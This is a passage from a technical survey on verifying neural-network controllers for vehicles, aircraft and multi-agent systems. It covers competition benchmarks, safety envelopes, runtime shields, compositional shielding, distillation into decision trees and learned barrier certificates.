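VNN-COMP has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. The networks entered in 2026 vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
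| LinearizeNN | approximating controllers | 203,000 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet | image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and solvers did not necessarily settle every query about them in time. The parameter count is a poor guide to whether a solver can prove the envelope obligation. Robustness queries about image networks typically concern small changes to a single image, while the envelope obligation covers every state in the invariant. Teuber and colleagues note that solvers for local robustness queries sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons. The largest network they had verified over its full input range had 270.

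The kind of query they needed is becoming more common, though. The 2026 competition introduced a version of its specification language that allows nonlinear conditions and queries about several networks, and the competition's benchmarks include 50 nonlinear queries about cruise control.

Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers tools that follow the network and the physical system together through time. Its long-standing benchmarks include a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, checked for 5 seconds, and a controller for a moving mass with three layers of 100 neurons, checked for 20 seconds. The tools' approximation errors can grow with every step, so long horizons are difficult. Teuber and colleagues tried four tools from the 2022 competition on their own cruise controller. Only one proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009%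 of the states. Their own method took 124 seconds to prove safety from all states for unlimited time. They chose a problem that suits their method, but the result shows the advantage of a known invariant.

All these guarantees also depend on the solver being correct. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, one entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved based on samples. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so such results can't replace the proof in the fourth step above.

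Rounding is a problem even for a sound solver, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic while a deployed network calculates with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that inputs very close to a boundary may change from safe to unsafe depending on how the software executes the network. At 20 m, our car has no margin, so an output of 0.0001 instead of 0 violates the envelope. The designer should therefore prove a slightly stricter condition than the car needs.

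### Cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues applied their method to networks for several systems. The table shows those for cars and aircraft:

| Network | ReLU neurons | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87–300 s |
| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | safe except at very small distances | 70–277 s |
| Collision avoidance, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | 270 each | safe if the other aircraft flies level | 17–21 min |
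| Collision avoidance, after six other advisories | 270 each | unsafe | 3.7–5.5 h |

The unsafe cruise controller caused crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs from states where the solver had found errors. This removed all the errors except at distances below 0.08 units, where an emergency brake has to take over. So a failed proof can help with retraining even though it doesn't identify a design decision to correct.

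The aircraft system uses a separate network for each previous advisory. In one counterexample, the advisory changed from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Two of the eight networks passed, but only when the other aircraft flew level. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks as well when they let the other aircraft climb or descend.

The airship had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Its network completed 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the solver found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the random wind used for training and testing. The analysis took 4.1 hours.

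### A highway and its simulator

The organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference provided a specification for highway driving, a simulator and trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves an envelope safe for two cars in a single lane. The proof allows the other car to change its acceleration at any time, and the controlled car's braking power and reaction time to vary within limits.

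The envelope restricts the car's acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers, the largest of which determines whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. Prebet and colleagues therefore added an intermediate controller with three outputs and proved that it refines the original one. KeYmaera X checked this proof in about 4 seconds and the longest proof in the development in 105 seconds, while checking the networks took hours.

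Prebet and colleagues trained two networks and tested each in 1,000 simulated drives. The first has two layers of 256 neurons, according to their conference slides. The second has two layers of only 16 neurons, and they made the car in front brake hard more often during its training.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test crashes, car in front brakes hard | 996 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
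| Cars in the query | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Solver time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

In normal traffic, the first network also had no crashes in 1,000 test drives. The solver still found thousands of dangerous inputs for both networks, so neither satisfies the obligation. It found them because it searches all states in the invariant, not only those that a test happens to reach. The number of crashes doesn't show which network is safer, since the queries covered different numbers of cars and each crash came from a deliberately chosen starting point.

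Some of the failures had to do with differences between the written specification and the simulator:

- In the specification, "brake" always slows the car down if it is moving. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore accelerates to 15 m/s when it "brakes". Prebet and colleagues changed this setting and trained new networks.
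- The specification allows the car in front to brake as hard as it can, but in the simulator it rarely does. The first network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond.
- The specification allows the controlled car's braking power to vary, while the simulator always provides the maximum.
- The simulator seems to start from only a small part of the permitted states.
- It calculates motion in discrete time steps, whereas the proof uses continuous motion.

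The last difference produced an apparent contradiction. In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the safety proof rules out. When Prebet and colleagues used shorter time steps, the car no longer crashed under full braking, but in almost all cases it still crashed under the network's control. In our own example of the effect of long time steps, a car that brakes fully from 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. If a simulator moves the car at its old speed throughout each step, it needs 10.5 m with steps of 0.1 seconds and 15 m with steps of one second. A car that starts braking exactly 10 m from an obstacle would therefore crash in the simulator even though the proof counts it as safe.

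Prebet and colleagues treat the written specification as correct, but they acknowledge that in other projects the simulator may be the better description. Refinement can't determine which is more accurate. If real cars respond to "brake" as they do in the simulator rather than as specified, a proof based on the specification doesn't apply to them.

### Several networks acting together

The highway proof lets the other car choose any acceleration within its limits, so it holds whether a person, a program or another network controls that car. If every agent has an envelope of this kind, n agents need n queries, and a fleet of identical agents with the same network needs only one. The other car has the same function as the external actions used earlier to split a model between teams.

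This works only if the assumptions about the other agents are general enough. For the query with up to five cars, Prebet and colleagues assumed that, from the third car on, each car is faster than the one behind it. This is often false in real traffic. Dropping the assumption would require an envelope that is safe for a whole line of cars.

Separate queries also can't verify a property that depends on the combination of choices. Recall the two carts that must meet at either the north gate or the south gate. Each network may choose either gate, but both must choose the same one. The solver has to show that the following formula, and the same formula with the gates exchanged, has no solution:

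Inv(y) ∧ Obs₁(y, o₁) ∧ Obs₂(y, o₂) ∧ π₁(o₁) = north ∧ π₂(o₂) = south

In a joint query, the verifier has to consider the cases of both networks together. With ten undecided neurons in each network, there can be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, compared with 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases for two separate queries. The termination obligation can also require a joint query, because each agent may decline an action, expecting another to act.

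In 2020, Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed a method that doesn't need an invariant. It applies to neural-symbolic systems, in which each agent uses a neural network to interpret its surroundings and a hand-written rule to choose an action. It checks what agents can achieve within a fixed number of steps, including what a coalition can enforce against the other agents.

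It translates the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with sum x between l < 0 and u > 0 and output z, the program contains a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, and the inequalities

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force z = x if δ = 1 and z = 0 if δ = 0. A solution of the whole program describes a complete run of the system, for example one that ends in a collision.

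Every agent needs a new copy of its network for every step. Two agents with 270 neurons each, followed for ten steps, can therefore need 5,400 such variables, and the result covers only those ten steps. The envelope obligation needs at most 270 for each agent and covers any number of steps, but someone has to find the invariant first. Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on aircraft using a prototype collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory, a class believed to be larger than NP.

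In 2024, Kouvaros, Botoeva and Cosmo De Bonis-Campbell extended the approach to any number of agents built from the same template. They reduce the problem to checking a system with a limited number of agents, much like the cutoffs described earlier. The properties they verify still cover only a fixed number of steps.

### When the input is an image

In all the case studies with a safety proof, the network receives numbers such as positions and speeds. If it receives a camera image instead, Obs(y, o) has to hold for every image o that the camera could produce in state y, in any light or weather and with any dirt on the lens. Nobody can write a formula for this set of images, so the obligation can't be stated exactly.

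One response is to prove that the network's answer doesn't change if each pixel of a given image changes slightly. This is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't cover a different image of the same scene. Another is to describe the images with a second network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and a few numbers that vary the surroundings. The solver analyses the generator and the network that processes the image as one system, with only 5 inputs but up to 68 million parameters. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to argue that these include what the real camera would record.

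The designer can also separate perception from control with a contract. Suppose the contract limits the error in the perception network's distance estimate to 1 m. If the estimate is 20 m, the obstacle may be only 19 m away, so a car at 10 m/s can no longer keep its speed and has to brake at about 0.41 m/s² or more. A solver can prove that the control network brakes hard enough for every error up to 1 m. The 1 m limit remains an assumption, because it is again a claim about all possible images.

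Some observations make the obligation impossible to satisfy. If two states in the invariant can produce the same image, the network's output has to be safe in both. For the car and the obstacle, full braking is always safe, so such an output exists. But in the highway model, the safe fallback is to brake when the other car is ahead and to accelerate when it is behind. If the sensors can't distinguish these situations when the cars are close together, there may be no output that is safe in both. More training can't solve this, so the designer has to add a sensor or strengthen the envelope to keep the car out of such situations.

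## Can a verified guard stand in for a verified network?

The envelope obligation requires a proof about every output of a trained network, and the solvers found counterexamples for most of the networks described so far. The designer can instead leave the network unverified and put a small program, called a shield, between it and the vehicle's controls. The shield lets an action through only if it lies in the control envelope. In the model, the network becomes a component that can output any action at any time, and the designer proves that the system is safe regardless.

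### A shield for the bridge

In the one-pass token design, a policy could only strengthen the guards of a cart's actions, but a real cart does whatever its policy picks. A shield removes this difference. If r is the action that the policy requests and H(y) is the guard of action α, the shielded cart carries out α only when

r = α ∧ H(y)

The earlier safety argument then applies to the real cart, even if its policy picks actions at random. So the carts can't meet if each cart's shield rejects *enter* when the cart doesn't have the token and rejects *pass* while the cart is on the bridge. Without the second rule, A could enter the bridge and pass the token to B, and B's shield would let B in while A is still there.

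The shield does not, however, guarantee liveness. If only B can act and its policy never selects the action to enter, the shield has nothing to reject, and both carts still wait forever.

A shield that can also start actions solves this problem. Suppose the carts act in rounds. After ten rounds without a permitted request, the shield on the cart with the token makes that cart leave the bridge if it is on it and enter if it is not. Some cart therefore always acts eventually, so the termination obligation holds for every policy. Convergence also holds, with the variant 11p + k, where p is the number of passes left and k is the number of rounds until the shield acts. An idle round lowers k by one, and a pass lowers 11p by 11 while raising k by at most 10.

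The shielded carts now refine the bridge specification whatever their networks do. But the shield may send a cart across when the cart's policy would have it wait for a good reason, such as a heavy load. One cart can still starve the other, because the specification allows it.

### A car with a black-box controller

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) uses a related arrangement, the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the car. A decision module switches between it and a simple baseline controller, the fallback.

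The car has to cross two lanes and stop at a target on the shoulder. Kobayashi and colleagues divide this task into four parts and model two in detail, the change to the shoulder lane and the final stop. Each has three machines. For the final stop, they are:

1. A single event, *run*, gives the car any new position and speed that it can physically reach in one cycle, as long as the invariant still holds. The invariant is v²/(2b) ≤ d, where v is the speed, b the comfortable braking rate and d the distance to the target.
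2. *Run* splits into four events, depending on which controller is active before and after the cycle. The advanced controller's behaviour remains arbitrary within the limits of *run*.
3. The baseline controller gets a definite manoeuvre. It keeps the speed constant for d/v − v/(2b) seconds and then brakes for v/b seconds. At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and 40 m to go, it cruises for three seconds, brakes for two and stops exactly at the target.

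The most important proof obligations arise in the second machine. The invariant must hold after each cycle, whatever the advanced controller does during it. In addition, the decision module may leave this controller active only if the invariant will also hold after the next cycle, whatever the controller does then. The module therefore checks two cycles ahead, assuming full acceleration. Kobayashi and colleagues found this switching condition while attempting the proof, much as Li and Smith discovered missing requirements through failed obligations.

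The condition is cautious because the switch has no access to the action the network chooses and must allow for the worst one. With one-second cycles and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², a car at 10 m/s could travel 24 m in two cycles and reach 14 m/s, from which it needs another 19.6 m to stop. The advanced controller can therefore keep control only if at least 43.6 m remain. The earlier envelope checked the network's chosen action, so it allowed a car to keep driving at 10 m/s with only 20 m left.

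Rodin generated the obligations, but Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove all of them by hand. The model needs real numbers, and Rodin's automatic provers are weak with the extension that supplies them. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The other vehicles stay in their lanes and never change speed. The proof for the lane change uses this to show that the gap to the car in front cannot shrink while the baseline controller drives. Prebet and colleagues, by contrast, let the other car accelerate and brake as it likes within its limits.
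- The advanced controller never exceeds the speed limit or reverses. The guards of *run* exclude both, but the decision module doesn't enforce them, so a real car would need a speed limiter as well.
- The sensors are exact.

The invariant ensures that the car can still stop at the target, but not that it gets there. If the advanced controller stops the car 100 m short, every invariant holds and the decision module does not intervene. If it stops the car 5 m short, the two-cycle check fails, because 4 m of travel plus 1.6 m of braking is more than 5 m, and the baseline controller takes over. But this controller never accelerates, so the car stays where it is.

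### An enforcer for the highway agents

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested a shield on the trained agents from the ABZ 2025 highway. The shield is an executable model in Asmeta, a set of tools for systems described by guarded rules. In every cycle, the shield reads the agent's observation and chosen action, and may replace the action.

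The main rule is to brake if the gap to the car in front is no larger than

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2β) − w²/(2β′)

or zero if this is negative. Here, v is the car's speed, a its maximum acceleration, ρ its response time and β its braking rate, while w and β′ are the speed and maximum braking rate of the car in front. The formula adds the distance that the car covers before it reacts to its braking distance, then subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. Some versions of the enforcer also accelerate when the gap is large or move to the right when that lane is free.

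The organisers supplied standard agents and adversarial ones, which they had trained to crash. Bombarda and colleagues ran each simulation for up to 100 seconds:

| Agent | Crashes without enforcer | Crashes with enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one lane | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Standard, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial, one lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Adversarial, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
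| All | 210 of 400 | 1 of 800 |

Most of the prevented crashes involved agents that were trying to crash, so the total reduction is a poor estimate of the benefit for ordinary agents. It is still good evidence that the enforcer can control an untrusted policy.

The highest average overhead for any configuration was 6.07 seconds per run. That configuration made two decisions per simulated second, so the overhead was about 30 milliseconds per decision, which is small compared with the half second between decisions.

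The verification covers less than the tests might suggest. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove invariants such as "if the gap is too small, the next output is to brake". These invariants concern the enforcer's output and don't establish that braking prevents a collision. Bombarda and colleagues also point out that the enforcer can't guarantee a return to a safe state in every situation. Kobayashi and colleagues proved the connection between the controller and the car's motion but didn't report tests of their model on a trained network.

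### One shield for each agent

A joint shield for several agents has to read the whole state, so the agents must communicate constantly. The time needed to compute the shield also grows exponentially with the number of variables, because the number of states does. The standard algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the safety property, deletes each state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then permits exactly those actions that can't lead out of the remaining set.

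*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes a separate shield for each agent from the variables that agent observes. Its main example is a line of cars in which a learned policy controls every car except the front one. Each of these cars can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² or keep its speed. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay between 0 and 200 m, and two cars that collide come to a standstill.

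Giving each car a shield that controls its distance to the car in front is not enough. A car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once damaged, it can no longer control this distance. So no shield can guarantee the distance without an assumption about the car behind.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore put the agents in order. Let φᵢ be the guarantee of agent i. To compute agent i's shield, they remove from the model every step that a shield for φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁ would forbid, then reduce what is left to the variables that agent i observes. The shield must ensure φᵢ in this smaller model. For example, the rearmost car assumes nothing and guarantees not to hit the car in front, the next car relies on that guarantee, and so on. Because each agent relies only on earlier ones, the reasoning is not circular. The combined system is safe if the shields together allow at least one joint action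 in every state.

Computing local shields is much faster than computing a joint one. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the joint computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A local shield took 6.5 seconds, and because the cars are alike, the same shield works for all nine learned policies in a line of ten cars.

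Brorholt and colleagues also tested shields on a chemical plant with ten storage units that supply one another. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two can't meet its demand from outside suppliers alone, so its shield relies on a guarantee that the units before it won't run empty either. Computing the shields took less than a second. In both examples, the researchers chose the guarantees by hand, and they call choosing them an art.

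### Promises that depend on each other

Local shields can rule out useful cooperation. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the highest reward. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must forbid 1, so the agents can never choose (1, 0). If agent 2 is guaranteed to choose 0, agent 1's shield can permit 1.

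*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses such promises without ordering the agents. A contract consists of one safety promise for each agent, and together the promises must imply the global safety property. The algorithm searches for the largest set of states in which each agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of the agents' permitted actions keeps all the promises and keeps the system in the set. If the initial state is in this set, the contract is safe. The promises can depend on each other because the algorithm checks them all together, one step at a time.

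One of the six test environments has two doors that stay open only while an agent stands on a pressure plate. A third agent, the runner, has to pass through both, and until it reaches the goal it must always have a way back. An ordinary local shield keeps the runner out of the doorways because the other agents might step off their plates. The runner can pass if a contract commits the other agents to staying on them.

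In three of the six environments, ordinary local shields for the chosen safety property don't exist. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields and nearly as much as agents with a joint shield and a central controller. For a line of cars, the search covered 12,001 possible contracts and found 22 safe ones.

This flexibility requires Adalat and colleagues to search the global state space again, along with extra states that track the promises. The agents don't have to communicate while they act, but the method loses the main computational advantage of separate shields. Their line of cars has only two controlled cars, with speeds between 0 and 2.

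These methods also assume that agents act in simultaneous rounds. *VACS* (2026), which applies local shields to agents that reason together, excludes asynchronous updates from its guarantees. If agents act at different times, a permission may be out of date by the time an agent uses it, as in the look-then-drive fault.

### Shields that leave no way forward

Shields can prevent every collision and still leave the agents stuck. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested agents that move randomly on a small grid and can't communicate. Each sees only the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of its target. A cautious shield ignores most of the differences between observations, while a permissive one takes them into account. The table shows the share of runs with each result on a 4 × 4 grid:

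| Agents | Radius | Shield | Collision | No safe action | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | any | none | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

The cautious shield often makes agents stay where they are. With this shield, no agents collided, but fewer reached their targets than with no shield.

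Robots can also deadlock, each waiting for the other to move. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) and *LIVEPOINT* (2025) calculate a warning measure while the robots are running and change their behaviour only if it indicates a deadlock. *LIVEPOINT* uses the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity, which shows how symmetrical their encounter is, and then adjusts their speeds so that one clears the narrow space before the other arrives. The termination obligation would reveal such deadlocks at the design stage, but only if the model includes the shields and the actions the policies may decline to take.

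The "no safe action" column shows a different failure. An agent that is unsure of the state, as when a camera image fits more than one, is allowed only actions that are safe in every possible state, and there may be none. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same rule for a single agent. The zero in the collision column therefore offers little reassurance, because a real robot with no permitted action still does something, even if it only stands still.

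Better sensors make these failures less common. With three agents, increasing the radius from 1 to 2 reduced them from 41.4% to 2.2% of runs. Memory can also help. In an example from Yang and Yoshida, two agents see nothing, but their shields count steps and allow only a fixed sequence of moves that takes both agents to their targets. A model checker confirmed that neither a collision nor a shield failure can occur. This method requires a known starting position because the agents have no other way to determine where they are.

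### A shield with wrong information

A shield can check an action only against the state that its sensors report, and this limitation led to the only crash with the Asmeta enforcer. The agent observes only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so it can miss a car in its own lane if four others are closer. The enforcer doesn't intervene when the observation contains no car in front. In the crash, the car ahead became visible only while the agent was overtaking a vehicle in another lane, and with one decision per second, the enforcer reacted too late. No crash occurred in 100 runs with two decisions per second, but the observation can still omit the car ahead at that rate.

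Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin based on the largest possible sensor error. In the stopping example above, the advanced controller needed 43.6 m to keep control at 10 m/s. If the measured distance can be wrong by 1 m, the threshold rises to 44.6 m. An error of 1 m/s in the speed has a larger effect, because a car that is really travelling at 11 m/s needs 48.5 m.

The margin works only if the error never exceeds its limit. That is harder to guarantee if the shield and the network use the same camera, since an image that misleads the network may mislead the shield too. Giving the shield a separate sensor, such as radar, makes it less likely that both will fail together.

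### Policies that perform worse under a shield

A policy trained without an enforcer may end up in unfamiliar situations when the enforcer replaces its actions. On the single-lane highway with one decision per second, the standard agent covered 0.97 km without the enforcer. It covered only 0.08 km when the enforcer applied a very strict rule, which assumes that the car in front is standing still. The enforcer braked until the car in front was out of sight and then stopped intervening, but the agent kept slowing down until it stopped. The agent covered 0.89 km with the ordinary distance rule, and 1.44 km when the enforcer also applied the rule to accelerate when the gap is large. With both rules, the enforcer replaced 40% of the agent's decisions.

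The usual reply is to train the policy with the shield in place, so that it learns to choose well among the permitted actions. Brorholt and colleagues trained the cars one after another under their shields, with costs that rose with the distances between cars. Their best policy had an average cost of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving under the same shields. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard training method for multiple agents, averaged 16,854 without a shield, but it kept the cars so close together that they risked crashing. In the chemical plant, training under the shields gave the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy. The training methods also differed, so the shields may not account for the whole difference.

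Training with the shield isn't always necessary. In a 3 × 3 grid, Yang and Yoshida found that policies given the permissive shield only after training did about as well as policies trained with it, and both did better than policies with the cautious shield.

The shield that permits the most actions isn't necessarily the best, because a stricter contract can make it easier for agents to learn to cooperate. Adalat and colleagues therefore let the training procedure try different contracts and favour those that lead to more reward. The procedure may switch contracts only between episodes, and only to ones that have already passed the safety check, so safety doesn't depend on what the agents learn.

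A policy trained under a shield never experiences the consequences of the actions that the shield blocks, so it may never learn to avoid them. If the shield later fails or someone switches it off, the policy may be more dangerous than one that learned to avoid collisions without a shield.

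## Can distilled models, learned certificates or measured success rates replace the proof?

The envelope obligation covers every state in the invariant and every observation that can arise there. If a solver can't settle it, or nobody has found a suitable invariant, researchers turn to other evidence about the trained policy. The alternatives differ mainly in which cases they cover:

| Method | What someone establishes | Cases covered |
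|---|---|---|
| Distillation | a simpler copy of the policy has the property | all states of the copy's model, but the copy's accuracy only on sampled states |
| Learned certificate | a trained function works as an invariant or a variant | all states if a solver has checked the conditions, otherwise sampled states |
| Success rate | the policy usually completes its task | an average over test runs |

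### Drone policies copied into decision trees

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies teams of drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets in runs of at most 200 steps. In each step, a drone makes one of five moves and sends its neighbours one of 128 messages.

Farooq and Iqbal consider the drones' neural networks too hard to verify directly, so they train a decision tree to imitate each one. The tree applies a series of yes/no checks, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, and then outputs a move. With five drones, each tree contains about 1,800 checks. They trained the trees on 100,000 decisions and tested them on 20,000 others. The trees' moves matched the networks' in 97.9% of the test decisions with five drones, and in 96.8% with seven.

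PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then analyses the trees. Analysing all five trees at once would produce too many states, so PRISM checks for collisions between two drones at a time. The other drones move at random, according to statistics from 1,000 further runs. The sum of the collision probabilities for all pairs is an upper limit on the probability of any collision in the team, provided the probability for each pair is right.

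For five drones, the trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. In one of the two failures, the drones found all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%.

The trees disagree with the networks on 2.1% of decisions. If this rate is constant, each network makes about 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 moves per full-length run that its tree would not make. If the disagreements are also independent, a tree matches its network throughout such a run only about 1.4% of the time. Only 7% of the disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, so it is plausible that few of them affect collisions. But 7% still amounts to about 0.3 disagreements per drone per full-length run.

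The statistics for the other drones are a second source of error, and Farooq and Iqbal make an arithmetic slip when they bound it. They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points in each pair's collision probability. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error is at most 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, yet they conclude that the collision probability stays well below 1%. This error bound alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the estimate of 0.41% for seven drones gives a worst case of about 2.1%. Even for five drones, which form 10 pairs, the worst case is 0.3% + 0.8% = 1.1%.

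The figure of 0.08 is how much the whole team's collision probability changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the number of runs behind the statistics, so it is not a proven maximum either.

They also ran the real networks 10,000 times from random starting positions. The drones collided in 0.2% of these runs, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. This is better evidence for the 1% limit than the analysis of the trees, because the runs test the real networks and the whole team at once. Model checking would be most useful for accidents too rare to appear in simulations, such as one in ten million runs, but the trees' errors in copying the networks are far larger than such probabilities.

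A designer could remove the first source of error by using the trees to control the drones. This might reduce performance somewhat compared with the networks, which found all three targets in 48.2% of runs. The statistics for the other drones would still be approximate.

### How errors per step add up

For a copy that is usually right, we can use a weaker relation than trace inclusion. C is an approximate refinement of A with error η if, for every set of observable traces, the probability that C produces a trace in the set is at most η higher than the largest probability that A allows. With η = 0, C has no chance of producing a forbidden trace. Errors add along a chain of refinements, so two steps with errors of 1% and 2% give a total error of at most 3%.

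A bound for each step can give a bound for whole runs. Suppose that, from any pair of related states, the next concrete step matches an abstract step except with probability at most ε. If we run the two systems side by side, they produce the same trace until the first mismatch. A mismatch occurs within H steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is never more than Hε. Therefore

P_C(bad) ≤ P_A(bad) + Hε

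where P_A(bad) is the largest probability of a bad run that A allows.

Farooq and Iqbal state a bound of this form for their trees. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, it puts the collision probability below 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge this and rely on the simulated runs instead. The formula also covers only one policy. With n drones, the error term grows to nHε, because a mismatch by any drone can change the run.

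The limit of 1% leaves 0.7 percentage points for errors, so with five drones the trees could disagree with the networks on at most 0.007/(5 × 200) of decisions, or seven per million. A test with 20,000 decisions can't establish such a low rate. Even if the trees had matched the networks on all of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 150 per million at 95% confidence.

The bound is useful only if ε is small compared with 1/(nH). The error rate must also hold in every state the system can reach, or at least on average over the runs that actually occur. A rate measured from random starting positions doesn't apply to drones that start close together. As H grows, the bound eventually exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee for a system that runs indefinitely.

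However, errors don't accumulate in every system. If a shield blocks all actions outside the envelope, a wrong choice can reduce performance but not safety. Some systems also correct earlier errors. Suppose a car starts exactly on its planned path, each step adds at most 2 cm of error, and the steering removes 10% of the existing error per step. The error then never exceeds 2 cm / 0.1 = 20 cm, so a designer who widens the safety margin by 20 cm has a guarantee that holds however long the car drives.

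### Barrier functions as learned invariants

The envelope method needs an invariant, and so far a person has had to find it. A barrier function is an invariant in numerical form, which a neural network can learn. It assigns a number h(x) to every state x. Let S be the set of states in which h(x) ≥ 0, all of which must be safe. In the definition that Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control*, use, the rate of change ḣ must satisfy

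ḣ(x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in S

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside S, h may fall. On the edge of S, where h = 0, it can't fall any further, so the system never leaves S.

For the car that must stop before an obstacle, the invariant v²/10 ≤ d gives the barrier function h = d − v²/10. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/5), which is 0 under full braking. If we choose α(h) = h, the condition becomes

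d − v²/10 ≥ v(1 + a/5)

At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, this permits an acceleration of at most −2.5 m/s², which is the value the two-neuron network produced in the earlier example.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to represent h, often together with the policy. The training procedure samples states and penalises violations of the condition. Training alone shows only that the function works for most of these samples. The function becomes a certificate when a solver proves that no state in S violates the condition. The result is then as strong as a proof with a hand-written invariant, regardless of how the function was found.

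In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) combine training and verification for teams of agents. A network verifier searches for violations, and training continues on the states where it finds them. Zhou, Wu and Yang criticise an earlier method, which also trained barrier functions for large teams, for lacking formal verification.

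In their approach, each agent i has its own function hᵢ, which depends only on the agent and a limited number of nearby agents. It must satisfy

ḣᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ

where the sum covers agent i and its current neighbours, and μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j. Suppose all agents are safe and hᵢ has just fallen to 0. The term for agent i vanishes and the others are not negative, so hᵢ can't fall any further. Each agent can therefore rely on the others' safety at that moment, much like the agents in the earlier contracts with a one-step delay.

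Zhou and colleagues also train a variant Vᵢ for each agent, known as a Lyapunov function. It measures how far the agent is from its goal. For two agents, the conditions could be

V̇₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂

If agent 2 is far from its goal, V₁ may increase for a while. But the sum V₁ + V₂ decreases at a rate at least equal to its current value, so both agents approach their goals. A conventional certificate is a single function of all the agents' states, which is hard to train and verify for a large team. Zhou and colleagues instead train the functions on small systems and transfer them to larger ones with the same local structure.

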